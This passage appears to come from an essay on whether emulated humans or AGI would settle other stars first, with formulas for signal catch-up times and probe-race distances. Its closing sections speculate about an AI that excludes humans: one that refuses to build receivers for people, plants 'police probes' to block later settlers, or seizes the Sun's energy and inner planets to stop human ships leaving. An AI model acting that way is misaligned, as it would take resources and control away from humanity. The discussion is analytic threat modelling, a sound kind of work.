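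Practical questions would remain, such as Hanson's about which of a person's copies should get a Christmas card and which should be punished for another's crime. Before leaving, a settler might agree that the copy on Earth keeps the house and the marriage and the copy on the ship gets the land at Alpha Centauri. The travelling copy would remember agreeing to this, but only she would wake up four light years from her husband.

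### How much the order of arrival matters

AGI will probably come before emulation, but emulated people could still take part in settling space. Wiley assumes that most intelligent species develop both uploading and AI before they can travel between stars. Hein and Baxter expected AGI and the first interstellar missions at about the same time, in the middle of this century, but those missions need not carry settlers. If ships that can found a settlement aren't ready until 2100, emulated people could be aboard even under most of the slow forecasts for emulation.

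AGI might speed up spaceflight as well, and a ship might leave before anybody could emulate a person. People could still catch up by signal. A ship travelling at a fraction v of light speed takes d/v years to reach a star d light years away, and a signal takes d years. The people can therefore leave later than the ship by

d/v − d = d × (1/v − 1)

years and arrive at the same time. For Alpha Centauri and a ship at a tenth of light speed, that is 39 years, plus however long the machines need to build a receiver. For a star 50 light years away, it is 450 years. On these timescales, a delay of a few decades between AGI and emulation hardly matters, as long as the AI builds the receiver and lets people use it.

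An AI that had no use for people might build nothing of the kind. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that whoever expands first gains a large advantage, and that about two rounds of copying would be enough to reach every star within range. The first wave could leave "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone else from building. Human settlers who came later might then find every system either occupied or empty but off limits.

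How much a head start is worth depends on speed. Suppose AI probes leave L years before the human ships and travel at v₁, while the human ships travel at v₂, both as fractions of light speed. If the human ships are faster, they draw level at a distance of

L × v₁ × v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

light years. With a 20-year head start, probes at a tenth of light speed would lose their lead to ships at a fifth of light speed after four light years, just short of Alpha Centauri. Probes at half light speed would stay ahead of ships at 80 per cent for about 27 light years. If both travel at the same speed, the AI gets to every star first.

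An AI that had taken over the Sun's energy and the material of the inner planets could also stop human ships from leaving, so losing control of the solar system would matter more than losing a race to any star. Even if people kept or shared that control, they might arrive at stars that AI already held. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that nobody had worked out whether the defenders of an occupied galaxy could keep new probes out. If they could, the goals people gave the first successful probes might determine who lived in the galaxy for as long as it had stars.
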